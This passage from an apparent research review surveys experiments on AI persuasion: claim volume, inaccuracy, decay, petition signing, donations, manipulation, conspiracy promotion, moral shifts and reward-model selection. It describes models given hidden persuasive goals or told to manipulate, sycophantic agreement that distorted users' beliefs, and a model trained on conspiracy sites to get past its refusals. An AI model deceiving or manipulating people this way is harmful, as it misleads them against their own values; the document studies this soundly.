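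The handicap also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. People's ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned from it both fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their sense of being understood and their enjoyment fell by about half as much, and they found the AI more human. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved. The analysis used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 moves opinions about as much as going from 20 to 40.

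The number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 a conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a rise from about three to fewer than five. The handicapped AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was only about as persuasive. Each claim from a debater therefore seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because debaters chose or explained their claims better. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims and included the handicapped AI, human persuaders were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

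The researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, either. The handicap changed length, delay and number of claims together, and any of them might matter. A person who gets 300 words at once has less time to think of objections than one who gets 50 words after a pause. Even if the claims are what persuade people, they could do so in several ways. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one fact that matters to this person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item. Only the last would bypass a person's judgment.

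### False claims

Models were less accurate when they were pushed to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the *Science* experiments, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Training that made models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate.

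The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive. These contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all conversations. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with one in the average conversation.

This is probably because a model runs out of well-documented facts and starts inventing plausible ones. There may be five good statistics in favour of raising a particular tax, for example, when the model has to produce twenty-five. The inaccuracy would then result from the number of claims, and most of the evidence fits this. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make information up, it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.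 Rand said of the finding in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relation to how far opinions moved. People who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned just as much, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). This is presumably because someone in a 14-minute conversation has no time to look up whether a hospital's waiting list really fell by 18 per cent, and an invented figure looks exactly like a real one.

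A person in such a conversation therefore usually can't tell rational persuasion from manipulation. If Ana gave away her rent money after a conversation like this, she would most likely have done so because of a false belief.

In the expert experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. Accuracy may also vary with the political side a model argues for. Lin and colleagues instructed their models to be truthful, but those arguing for right-wing candidates still made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models know. If so, an honest operator could mislead voters without meaning to, and more in favour of one side than the other.

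### How long the change lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people from the three opinion experiments to rate the same stances again, and 2,782 did so. Their conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier, about ten for most people. Immediately after talking to AI, this group had moved by 12.9 points. At the follow-up, 1.9 points remained, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than that of the humans.

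In the *Science* experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. In the follow-up at ten months, 14 per cent remained. These figures come from different models and topics, so they don't form a single curve, but they suggest that most of the change fades within weeks and a small part lasts.

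Part of the change in opinion lasted ten months. People who had only been polite to the researchers, or had clicked carelessly, would have had no reason to keep a slightly different opinion for that long. The AI's effect also faded no faster than that of the human persuaders. Psychologists expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster than others, so this counts against the idea that AI persuades by overwhelming people until they stop thinking.

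The decay is the more important result for the question of values, because values last and a single conversation had only a small lasting effect. A temporary effect could still matter a great deal if the timing is right, such as when a campaign talks to voters the evening before an election.

### What this means for rhetoric

AI's measured advantage over expert persuaders comes from supplying more information, and several results suggest that it does not come from eloquence. In 71 per cent of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI was 6.0 points more persuasive than they were. AI also used fewer intensifying words and fewer hedges than people did, and its lead was just as large after adjusting for both.

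The models in these experiments defended left-wing and right-wing stances and rival candidates, and they moved people towards all of them. In this they come closer to the machine Wei Dai imagined, which would argue convincingly for whatever conclusion its owner chose, than to the bewitching speech Gorgias described. But they persuaded by piling up reasons, much as a well-read person who typed very fast and was sometimes careless about sources could do, and the shifts in opinion were modest, measured in points.

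A poem can't persuade by presenting many checkable claims. Twenty lines about a family on a roof might contain two or three, and a poem has no room for thirty more. If a model's verse moves people, it must do so through sound, story or feeling, and the advantage that researchers have measured in argument is no reason to expect a similar advantage in poetry.

Models do have some skill with words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI was as persuasive as world-class debaters who had prepared for weeks, and about five points more persuasive than ordinary people. Volume therefore explains the lead it had over the experts without those limits, but only part of its lead over ordinary people. The models also had little chance to be eloquent in the expert experiments because they were instructed to supply facts, so the lack of eloquence in the results is partly due to the design.

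The *Science* experiments included instructions to tell stories, and stories changed opinions less than facts did. That comparison favoured facts to some degree because it measured opinions on policy. In the health messages that Zebregs and colleagues pooled, stories beat statistics only on intentions, so measuring only attitudes will tend to miss some of the strength of stories. Hackenburg and colleagues ran one experiment on donations, in which AI raised more than professional canvassers, but the AI was instructed to give information.

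### What the experiments left out

The conversations in these experiments were all written, between two parties, and about a topic the researchers had chosen. None of the experiments used a poem, a sermon or a speech. A speech has a voice, a speaker with a reputation and often a crowd that reacts together. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, which suggests that voice alone may matter less than one might think, but nobody has run an equivalent test for a crowd.

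The stances were also far from people's deepest commitments. The debaters picked the ones they thought they could win, and the ten stances in the first of the *Science* experiments had moderate public support at the start, so opinions had room to move. None concerned whether to abandon a friend, leave a religion or spend the rent money. Candidates in a national election come closest, and the American effect was less than a third of the 13 points that AI achieved on British policies, though the models, conversation lengths and questions also differed.

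Participants in the experiments had signed up for paid surveys and agreed to talk. Outside a survey, someone who disagrees with a chatbot about immigration can close the window, and it is unclear how many people would read 1,900 words of argument from a stranger or a machine without being paid. Poems have an advantage here because people choose to read them and share them with friends.

Most people also had one conversation on a given issue. Plato feared the effect of years of the same kind of verse, and a companion chatbot or a daily newsletter could reach someone hundreds of times. Repetition might restore the effect each time it fades or build it up further, or people might grow bored and start to argue back. The follow-up doesn't show which would happen, because it measured the effect that remained after months without another conversation.

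Trust also grows with time, but the persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that text messages between friends, or from a doctor to a patient, can be unusually effective. They see this as a reason why a human whom the audience already knows might still be more persuasive than AI. The same reasoning applies to a model that someone has confided in every evening for a year.

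## Whether persuasion by a model leads people to act, and against which values

Researchers have recently measured whether a conversation with a model makes people more likely to sign a petition under their own name or give away money. Both actions require a little more commitment than changing an answer on a survey.

### Signing a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each person chatted by text with a model for about seven minutes. For most people, the model tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs, and the researchers had instructed it to hide this aim. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated, such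 as recycling.

Everyone then had the chance to sign, which meant opening a separate website, entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition and clicking a button. Only people who completed every step were counted. Those who had talked to a model that tried to persuade them were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. Conversations were assigned at random, so the persuasion caused the difference. The second experiment used strategies designed to produce action, which may explain part of the larger effect. But the one strategy used in both experiments also did better the second time (about 16 points, compared with 12), so newer models or different petitions probably mattered too.

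In the first experiment, a persuasive conversation also led people to give the organisation 8 pence more from a bonus worth between 50 pence and £4. They could click up to 100 times to earn money for it, and they clicked 2.3 more times, although this effect was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty. When offered the chance to move the donation to a different charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was. The different units make these results hard to compare, but the effect seems to have been larger on acts that required no money or effort than on those that did.

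### Which strategies worked

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 versions of the conversation, which combined five models with three kinds of instruction. The effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing had a correlation of 0.05, where 0 would mean that one effect doesn't help predict the other. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Both figures are very uncertain. With only eight strategies, the 95 per cent interval for the second runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link is still possible.

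The conversations that relied on facts are better evidence that opinions and acts respond to different things. In the first experiment, models told to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 under other instructions, but both produced about the same number of signatures. Across the versions of the conversation, how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their opinions (0.87) and hardly at all with signing (−0.15). The correlations were almost the same in the second experiment. So the claim density that explained much of AI's lead in arguments about policy seems to matter little for acts like signing a petition.

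The petition about mother pigs can illustrate the eight strategies. With *emotional activation*, the model tried to stir empathy and outrage, for example by vividly describing a sow's confinement and asking the person to imagine it. With *implementation intentions*, it got the person to say when, where and how they would sign, because people often fail to do what they intend for lack of a plan. With *identity labelling*, it told them they were the sort of person who acts on their values, so that signing would seem true to themselves. With *commitment escalation*, it led them from a mild agreement, perhaps that animals should not suffer needlessly, to a stated intention and then a pledge, so that not signing would look inconsistent. With *anticipated regret*, it had them picture how they would feel later if they had done nothing. Two strategies gave information, one about the issue and the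 other about what a single person's action achieves. For the last, the model was given descriptions of all the others and could choose among them.

All eight strategies increased signing. The combined strategy increased it most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and escalating commitment at 20.6. Facts about the issue had the smallest effect, 16.2 points, and the other four strategies fell in between. The effects on opinion varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were too small to distinguish from zero.

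The narrow range suggests that most of the effect came from what the conversations had in common, a few minutes of friendly attention to a cause followed by an opportunity to act. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage at all is the harder part. Emotional activation, the strategy closest to what a poem does, worked about as well as the others. A poem could not use the two individual strategies that did best, because it can't ask a reader when she plans to sign or build on her last answer.

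Some of these conversations were probably manipulative by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even though the causes were respectable. The models hid the purpose of the conversations, and escalating commitment works partly because people dislike looking inconsistent, which is not a reason to sign something.

### Mobilising and converting

Political scientists distinguish converting people, which means changing their minds, from mobilising them, which means getting those who already agree to act. In the petition study, the effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effects on signing were concentrated among people who had. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether this pattern arose only because supporters had no room left to move up the opinion scale, and concluded that it did not.

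So the models seem to have won signatures mostly by getting people to act on what they already cared about. Someone who thinks sows should not live in crates, and signs after talking about it for seven minutes, has acted on her own view, much as people seem to have done after watching the uplifting film clip in Schnall's experiment.

But a person can support a petition's cause and still have good reasons not to sign. She may want to keep her email address private or dislike being steered. If the conversation made her forget such a reason and sign, she acted against one of her values while acting on another, as Ana did when she forgot the rent. The experiment recorded what people signed, but we don't know how many were glad of it a month later. The results also don't show that values protect people from stronger pressure. An opponent whose rating rises from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale still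 doesn't want to sign, but a longer series of conversations might move her further, since many opponents of a policy changed sides in the experiments with expert persuaders.

### Giving money

Hackenburg and colleagues ended their work on expert persuaders with an experiment on donations to Save the Children. They chose the charity to suit the human competitors of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. These were 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the model to explain concretely what individual donations achieve. After a conversation of about ten minutes, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

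People who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more on average than a group that had chatted about something else, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers, but the model's lead seems to have come mainly from larger gifts. The canvassers had to type, though they were presumably used to talking to people in person.

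About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new chance to donate, and neither the model's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect. We would expect this if the model had briefly made people act on compassion they already had, but also if people had given under mild pressure and then thought no more about it. Whether people give again doesn't show whether they approve of having given the first time.

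A poem is closer to a short written appeal than to a conversation. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested such appeals in two experiments, each with about 650 Americans. Every participant saw six social media posts of at most 280 characters, each for a different cancer research charity. Participants did not know that GPT-4.5 had written three of the posts and people the other three. They could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

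In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 graduate and postgraduate students trained in behavioural science. The model's posts drew an average of 14.2 per cent of the bonus, and the students' posts drew 12.7 per cent. In the second, the writers were 164 ordinary Americans competing for $10 prizes. The model's posts drew 13.3 per cent and theirs drew 10.5 per cent. The difference is statistically reliable in both experiments but worth less than a third of a cent per post. Posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity drew no more money than generic posts in the first experiment and slightly more in the second.

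All six charities had the same purpose and every participant saw an appeal, so the experiments can show which posts attracted more of a gift, but not whether a post made anyone give who would otherwise have kept the money. Most people gave something, and they gave more to posts they found persuasive, though the correlations were moderate (0.34 and 0.38).

Few people would be ashamed to support any of the causes in these experiments. A more direct way to test whether a model can persuade people to act against their values is to give it an aim they do not share.

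### Models told to manipulate

In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting a person to oppose a policy, put more of a hypothetical $1,000 into a risky fund, or prefer one of two invented food supplements. One version was told to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. Another had the same goal but was told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments, so the results show how the model's effect compared with that of ordinary biased information.

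| | Cards | Model, told not to deceive | Model, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave some of a bonus to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested a bonus in the chosen funds | 52% | 60% | 62% |
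| Gave up some of a bonus for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The first three rows cover only people who started on the other side from the one the model or cards favoured. Chance could explain the differences in donations to a campaign and in spending on supplements, but not the increases in signing and investing. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the conversations caused those increases. But the petition and the campaign always matched the opinion the person stated at the end, and people could invest only in the mixture of funds they had just chosen. These acts therefore could not contradict what people said they thought, so the experiment can't show whether a model can get people to do what they still believe is wrong. It does show that models can change some people's preferences and that a few more people then act.

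The version told to manipulate used manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of its replies on policy, compared with 8.8 per cent for the other version, and usually did no better. People were less likely to change their views in the model's favour when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. The techniques were also counted by another model, which was only 57 per cent accurate on a set of difficult cases. Still, the results don't support the idea that emotional pressure is a model's most effective way to persuade.

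Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found much larger effects in a randomised trial with 233 people. The participants imagined themselves in a situation such as buying a product or dealing with a conflict, and rated four options, three of them harmful. In the emotional situations, where the harmful options were poor ways of coping such as blaming oneself, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases after talking to a model that secretly favoured one, compared with 12.8 per cent after talking to a neutral model. In the financial situations the rates were about 60 and 28 per cent, though the paper's abstract gives 36 per cent for the neutral model. Adding a list of established psychological tactics to the model's instructions made no difference. At least three quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative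 model called it helpful.

Participants in this trial risked no money or friendships, and people accept advice about an imaginary quarrel more easily than advice about their own. Those who followed the bad advice presumably still wanted to handle the quarrel well, but the model's advice misled them about how. They are like Ana in the version of her story where she acts on a false belief.

### Moving people towards conspiracy theories

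Models can also spread false beliefs about the world. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each to a model that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this version in both directions. There was no control group, but in earlier studies of this kind, people who discussed something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

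When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the rise shrank to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory. Belief still rose because a model can mislead by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out the context. Three of four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

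These people started near the middle of the scale, at about 55, so the experiments show that models can sway undecided people. Converting people who firmly reject a theory would be harder, and the experiments didn't test this. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reduced belief to below its starting level, at least when it immediately followed the first.

The fourth experiment also compared belief with something closer to action. People wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After a model had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok had argued for it, that share rose by fewer than nine points, a rise that could be due to chance, although belief had risen by more than 20. The researchers suggest that people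 take more care over what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, a person's concern for her reputation, or for honesty, may keep her from acting on a new belief. Participants did not publish the posts, because having them do so would have been unethical.

### Moral judgments

Conspiracy theories concern facts. Two experiments tested whether models can change moral judgments, which are closer to what we mean by values.

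Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules that no good outcome can override (deontology), and the other favored whatever produces the most well-being overall (utilitarianism). They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two versions.

To measure the effect, they used process dissociation, which compares answers to two kinds of dilemma. In one, a harmful act prevents a greater harm, so moral rules forbid the act but its consequences favour it. In the other, the act does too little good to justify the harm, so rules and consequences both count against it. Suppose a woman rejects the act in 90 per cent of dilemmas where it does little good and in 50 per cent of those where it prevents a greater harm. Her utilitarian score is the difference, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4,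 since only attention to consequences would lead her to treat the two kinds differently. Her deontological score is how often she rejects the act when consequences don't determine her answer, which is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on the deontological scale than people who had talked to the utilitarian model, who scored 0.98 higher on the utilitarian scale. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, although the first gap had shrunk by two fifths. In a second experiment, the change carried over to people's opinions on contested public policies.

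People answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some of the lasting effect may come from remembering the answers they had reached with the model. The two weeks are also short compared with the ten months over which most of AI's effect on policy opinions disappeared. Neither model reduced the other kind of concern. People who came to care more about rules, for example, did not care less about consequences. Strengthening one consideration and leaving the rest in place is more like what the poem did when it made the stranded family vivid to Ana. Even so, the new balance could lead a person to choose differently, perhaps without noticing why.

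In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Each person discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly pushed for a more lenient view if they had rated the act above 5, or a stricter view if they had rated it below 5. They discussed other acts with a neutral chatbot.

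Ratings of the acts people had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and stood at 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts people had judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 people had such cases. Ratings in the neutral conversations hardly changed, and participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, the shifts could also reflect the tendency of extreme ratings to drift there when people give them again. Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out.

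The paper's title claims more than its results support. On average, people still thought the harshly judged acts were quite wrong, and their ratings of the mildly judged ones stayed below the midpoint of the scale. The effects on how much people wanted to punish the wrongdoer were weak and inconsistent. Someone who finds nepotism slightly less shocking than she did two weeks ago probably has the same values as before. But both experiments assigned the conversations or cases to different models by design, so they show that a model can cause a change in moral judgment that outlasts the conversation.

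A model can also influence moral decisions just by agreeing with people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people read or had a conversation with a model about a personal conflict. People who got a flattering model were less willing to take steps to repair the relationship than people who got a less flattering one, by 28 per cent when the conversation was hypothetical and by 10 per cent when it was live. The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the effect. A user could care about her sister as much as ever but not think of her sister's side of the quarrel when deciding whether to apologise.

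### Harm after long reliance

Experiments can't follow people through years of confiding in a chatbot or ethically cause serious harm, so we have to rely on records of ordinary use to study these. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, using software that summarises them without showing them to the researchers. They looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to acts that don't fit their values.

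Researchers found about 50 cases in which someone sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached, usually to a partner, a former partner or a relative, and then regretted it. Users wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have listened to their intuition. Of the recorded cases, these come closest to a machine's words leading people to act against their values, because the users did act, sometimes lost a relationship as a result, and disowned what they had done. However, they had asked for the words, and Claude was not trying to persuade them of anything. People also regret messages they write without help, and there was no comparison group to show whether these users would have done better alone.

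In about 50 other cases, users came to believe, with the model's encouragement, in things such as a conspiracy to watch them, and then acted on those beliefs. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most expressed no regret, so Ana's test of whether she would want her money back would have missed the harm. In conversations that could distort a person's view of reality, the software usually found that Claude had agreed too readily with what the user already suspected, and seldom that it had invented something. Activating what is already in a person is therefore less harmless than the petition experiments suggest, since a suspicion can be activated as easily as compassion.

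Sharma and colleagues found that fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. They confirmed no case of a user adopting value judgments that weren't their own. But they could confirm a case only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation, and a person whose values had changed would be unlikely to do so. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to others.

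Teng and colleagues also mention the suicide of an adolescent who had been using a personalised chatbot. This case alone can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, because people who are already isolated or ill may turn to one more often. The 100 or so cases from Claude have the same problem. They show that people have come to harm while relying on a model, and the experiments show that models can cause smaller changes of the same kind, but nobody has connected the two kinds of evidence.

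### The missing experiment

To find out whether verse by a model can make people act against their values, researchers would first need to know those values. They could interview people, or have them choose between things they care about, a month before the experiment so that nobody connects the questions with the poem. The study could recruit people who strongly oppose testing medicines on animals. Some would read a poem by a model about a child who is alive because of a medicine tested on animals, others would read the same facts in plain prose, and others would read an unrelated poem. Everything in the texts would be true. Participants would have earned £20, rather than a bonus of a few pence, and would decide after reading whether to give part of it to a laboratory that does such tests. Before deciding, half of each group would see a reminder of what they had said a month earlier.

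Some weeks later, the researchers would offer a refund to everyone who gave money. Someone who asks for a refund has probably acted against her values by her own judgment. Someone who declines it and still opposes animal testing may have found that she cared about sick children more than she had thought. If she declines it and now supports animal testing, the poem may have changed an attitude or a value, and the researchers could ask her about other cases where the two concerns conflict to help tell which. If the reminder removes most of the poem's effect, the poem probably worked by making readers forget what they had said they cared about.

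If 5 per cent of the readers of an unrelated poem donated and the persuasive poem raised this to 8 per cent, such an experiment would need about 1,050 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Showing that verse did better than prose, say 8 per cent against 6.5, would take about 4,700 in each. Hackenburg and colleagues have run studies on this scale, so the size is feasible. The ethical limits are stricter, because a committee might allow an experiment that leaves someone £20 poorer and feeling guilty, but not one that leaves them unable to pay their rent.

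## How far training and selection could increase persuasive power

Most of the models in these experiments were ordinary commercial models given about a page of instructions. A persuader with enough money could go further by testing many versions of a text on real readers and keeping whichever works best, or by training a model on the results. The case that machine writing could become more persuasive than any human's rests mainly on this testing and training, and much less on any special talent in today's models.

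### Many drafts and quick feedback

A poet writing an appeal for flood victims might write ten drafts, show three to friends and publish one, and she would learn very little about its effect on readers. A model can write a thousand drafts in an afternoon, and a charity can send them to different people and count the donations each one brings in. The charity can then ask the model for new drafts that resemble the best ones and repeat the test. This process could find effects that no poet or psychologist knows about, because nobody has to understand why one poem raises more money than another.

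Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar argument about quality in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Cowen expected models to write poems worth almost 9 out of 10 within a few years, but doubted they would ever reach 10. Developers often train models against rubrics, or lists of scoring criteria, and he suspected that the very best poems have something no rubric includes. Altman answered that people who can't write a 10 can still recognise one, and that their judgments might be all the feedback a model needs in training. Cowen replied that humanity may decide which poems are great only collectively and over a long history.

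Training a model to write persuasive poems is easier than training it to write great ones, because the results can be measured sooner. A charity knows within days how much money a poem raised, and it doesn't need to know what critics will think of the poem in fifty years.

### Training for persuasion in the *Science* experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues built a version of this process for political conversations. They started with 56,283 conversations from their first experiment, in which they had measured how far each person's opinion moved. They cut each conversation into partial ones that ended after the first exchange, the second, and so on. Then they trained a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicts from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole would be. To stop it from learning chance patterns in the data, they also trained it to predict other things, such as the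 person's next message and whether the person would give the last reply a thumbs up.

They then used the reward model in new conversations. Suppose a woman says she opposes a higher tax on flights because her mother lives abroad. The persuading model writes 12 possible replies (20 in the last experiment), the reward model scores them, and the program sends her only the highest-scoring one. The same thing happens after her next message. To her, it looks like an ordinary conversation.

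The researchers also tried imitation, a simpler method in which they trained models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table compares the gains from these methods with those from better instructions and from larger models.

| Change | Effect before (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model, Llama 3.1 405B (large) | 7.6 | 2.1 |
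| Choosing replies with the reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, both Llama models | 7.3 | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |

Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent and instructions by up to 27 per cent, according to the paper's summary. The 51 per cent gain came from the small Llama model, which started from a low base. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that choosing among its replies made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model. A group with modest resources could therefore build such a system and ignore the safeguards that companies put on their own models.

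The evidence that selection can push the best models far beyond their present level is much weaker. The commercial models gained about 6 per cent in persuasiveness on average, and nothing in one of the two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also consider their results a lower bound, since the reward model could choose only among replies written under the same instructions. Letting it choose between, say, a story and a statistic might have produced a larger gain.

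A model's later training can matter as much as its size. The researchers' curve predicts a gain of 3.2 points for a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power as the largest they tested. Two versions of GPT-4o that they believed to be equal in size, and that differed only in the company's later training, were 3.5 points apart. Among commercial models, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion.

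They also estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the best model, instructions, tailoring and training. The 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2. The researchers based each prediction on the rest of the data, so lucky results did not inflate the estimate.

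### How much selection can add

Suppose a charity has a model write 100 poems about a flood, and the poems' true effects on readers' support for flood relief follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the charity could measure every effect perfectly and select the best poem, it could expect that poem to increase support by about 2.5 points more than the average one, because the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

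In practice the charity would have to estimate each poem's effect from a sample of readers, and some poems would score well by luck. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between poems. If the reliability is 0.25 and the true effects have a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The winning poem will appear to be 2.5 × 2 = 5 points better than average, but only a quarter of that lead is real, so the charity gains 1.25 points. In general, the gain equals the gain from perfect measurement times the square root of the reliability, here 2.5 × √0.25 = 1.25.

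Measuring the poems more reliably takes many more readers. If changes in individual readers' ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a reliability of 0.25 takes about 208 readers per poem, or 20,800 for 100 poems. A reliability of 0.9 would take more than half a million. With only 20,800 readers, the charity would do slightly better to test 20 poems on 1,040 people each than 100 poems on 208 each, for an expected gain of about 1.5 points. Each additional poem also adds less to the expected gain. Even with perfect measurement, the best of 10,000 poems would be only about 3.9 points above average.

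Selection could do better than this in two ways. A few poems might be far more persuasive than a bell curve predicts, and a large enough search would then find them. The charity could also repeat the process, asking for 100 new poems modelled on the winner. If every round added 1.25 points, eight rounds would add 10, about as much as the coached debaters achieved in conversation. But to keep adding that much, each round needs as much variety as the one before, and poems modelled on a single winner will probably resemble one another. The commercial models' uniform replies suggest that even the first round can lack variety.

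A reward model reduces the number of human readers needed, because it learns from all the old conversations at once and scores new replies without further testing. But its choices depend on the quality of the data, and noisy data may explain a disappointing result from a smaller project. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. They trained a small Llama model first on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to make texts more persuasive, and then on a collection of arguments. Texts written after the second stage changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts written after the first.

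In the last stage, Dalmiere and colleagues gave the model pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had moved a reader further. This added 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Each argument's score seems to have been the change in one reader's rating, which is a very unreliable measure. The *Science* experiments found the reverse, that imitation did nothing and learning from results helped, but they had far more data about results. The smaller study may not be strong evidence either way, since GPT-4's texts did no better in it than a neutral text.

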